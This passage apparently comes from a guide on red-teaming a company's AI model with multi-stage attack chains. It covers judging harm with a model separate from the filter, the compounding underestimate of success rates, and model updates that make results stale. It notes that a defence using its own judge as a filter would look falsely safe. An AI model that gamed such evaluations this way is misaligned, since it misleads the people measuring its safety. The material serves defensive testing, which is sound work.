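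This answer doesn't work for every harm. If the company wants to know whether a chain can make the assistant give bad advice, someone has to decide what counts as bad. A model may have to do most of the judging, and it shouldn't be the same model that filters the assistant's answers. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that uses the judge as its filter would look perfectly safe, because it would block everything the judge would flag.

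Testers may also miss the best attack at each stage, and the resulting underestimate grows with the number of stages. Suppose their best attack at each stage of a three-stage chain achieves only 70% of the success rate of the best possible attack. Their measured rate for the whole chain will be 0.7³, or about 34%, of the true rate, so a measured 12% could mean a real risk of 35%. The company should therefore treat its result as a minimum. A chain that works still reveals a real leak the company can act on, but a low success rate doesn't prove that the system is safe.

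If the company rents its model from a provider, an unannounced update can make the test results out of date. The company can ask the provider for a fixed version. Where that isn't possible, it can send the same small set of test messages every day and repeat the larger test when the answers change noticeably.
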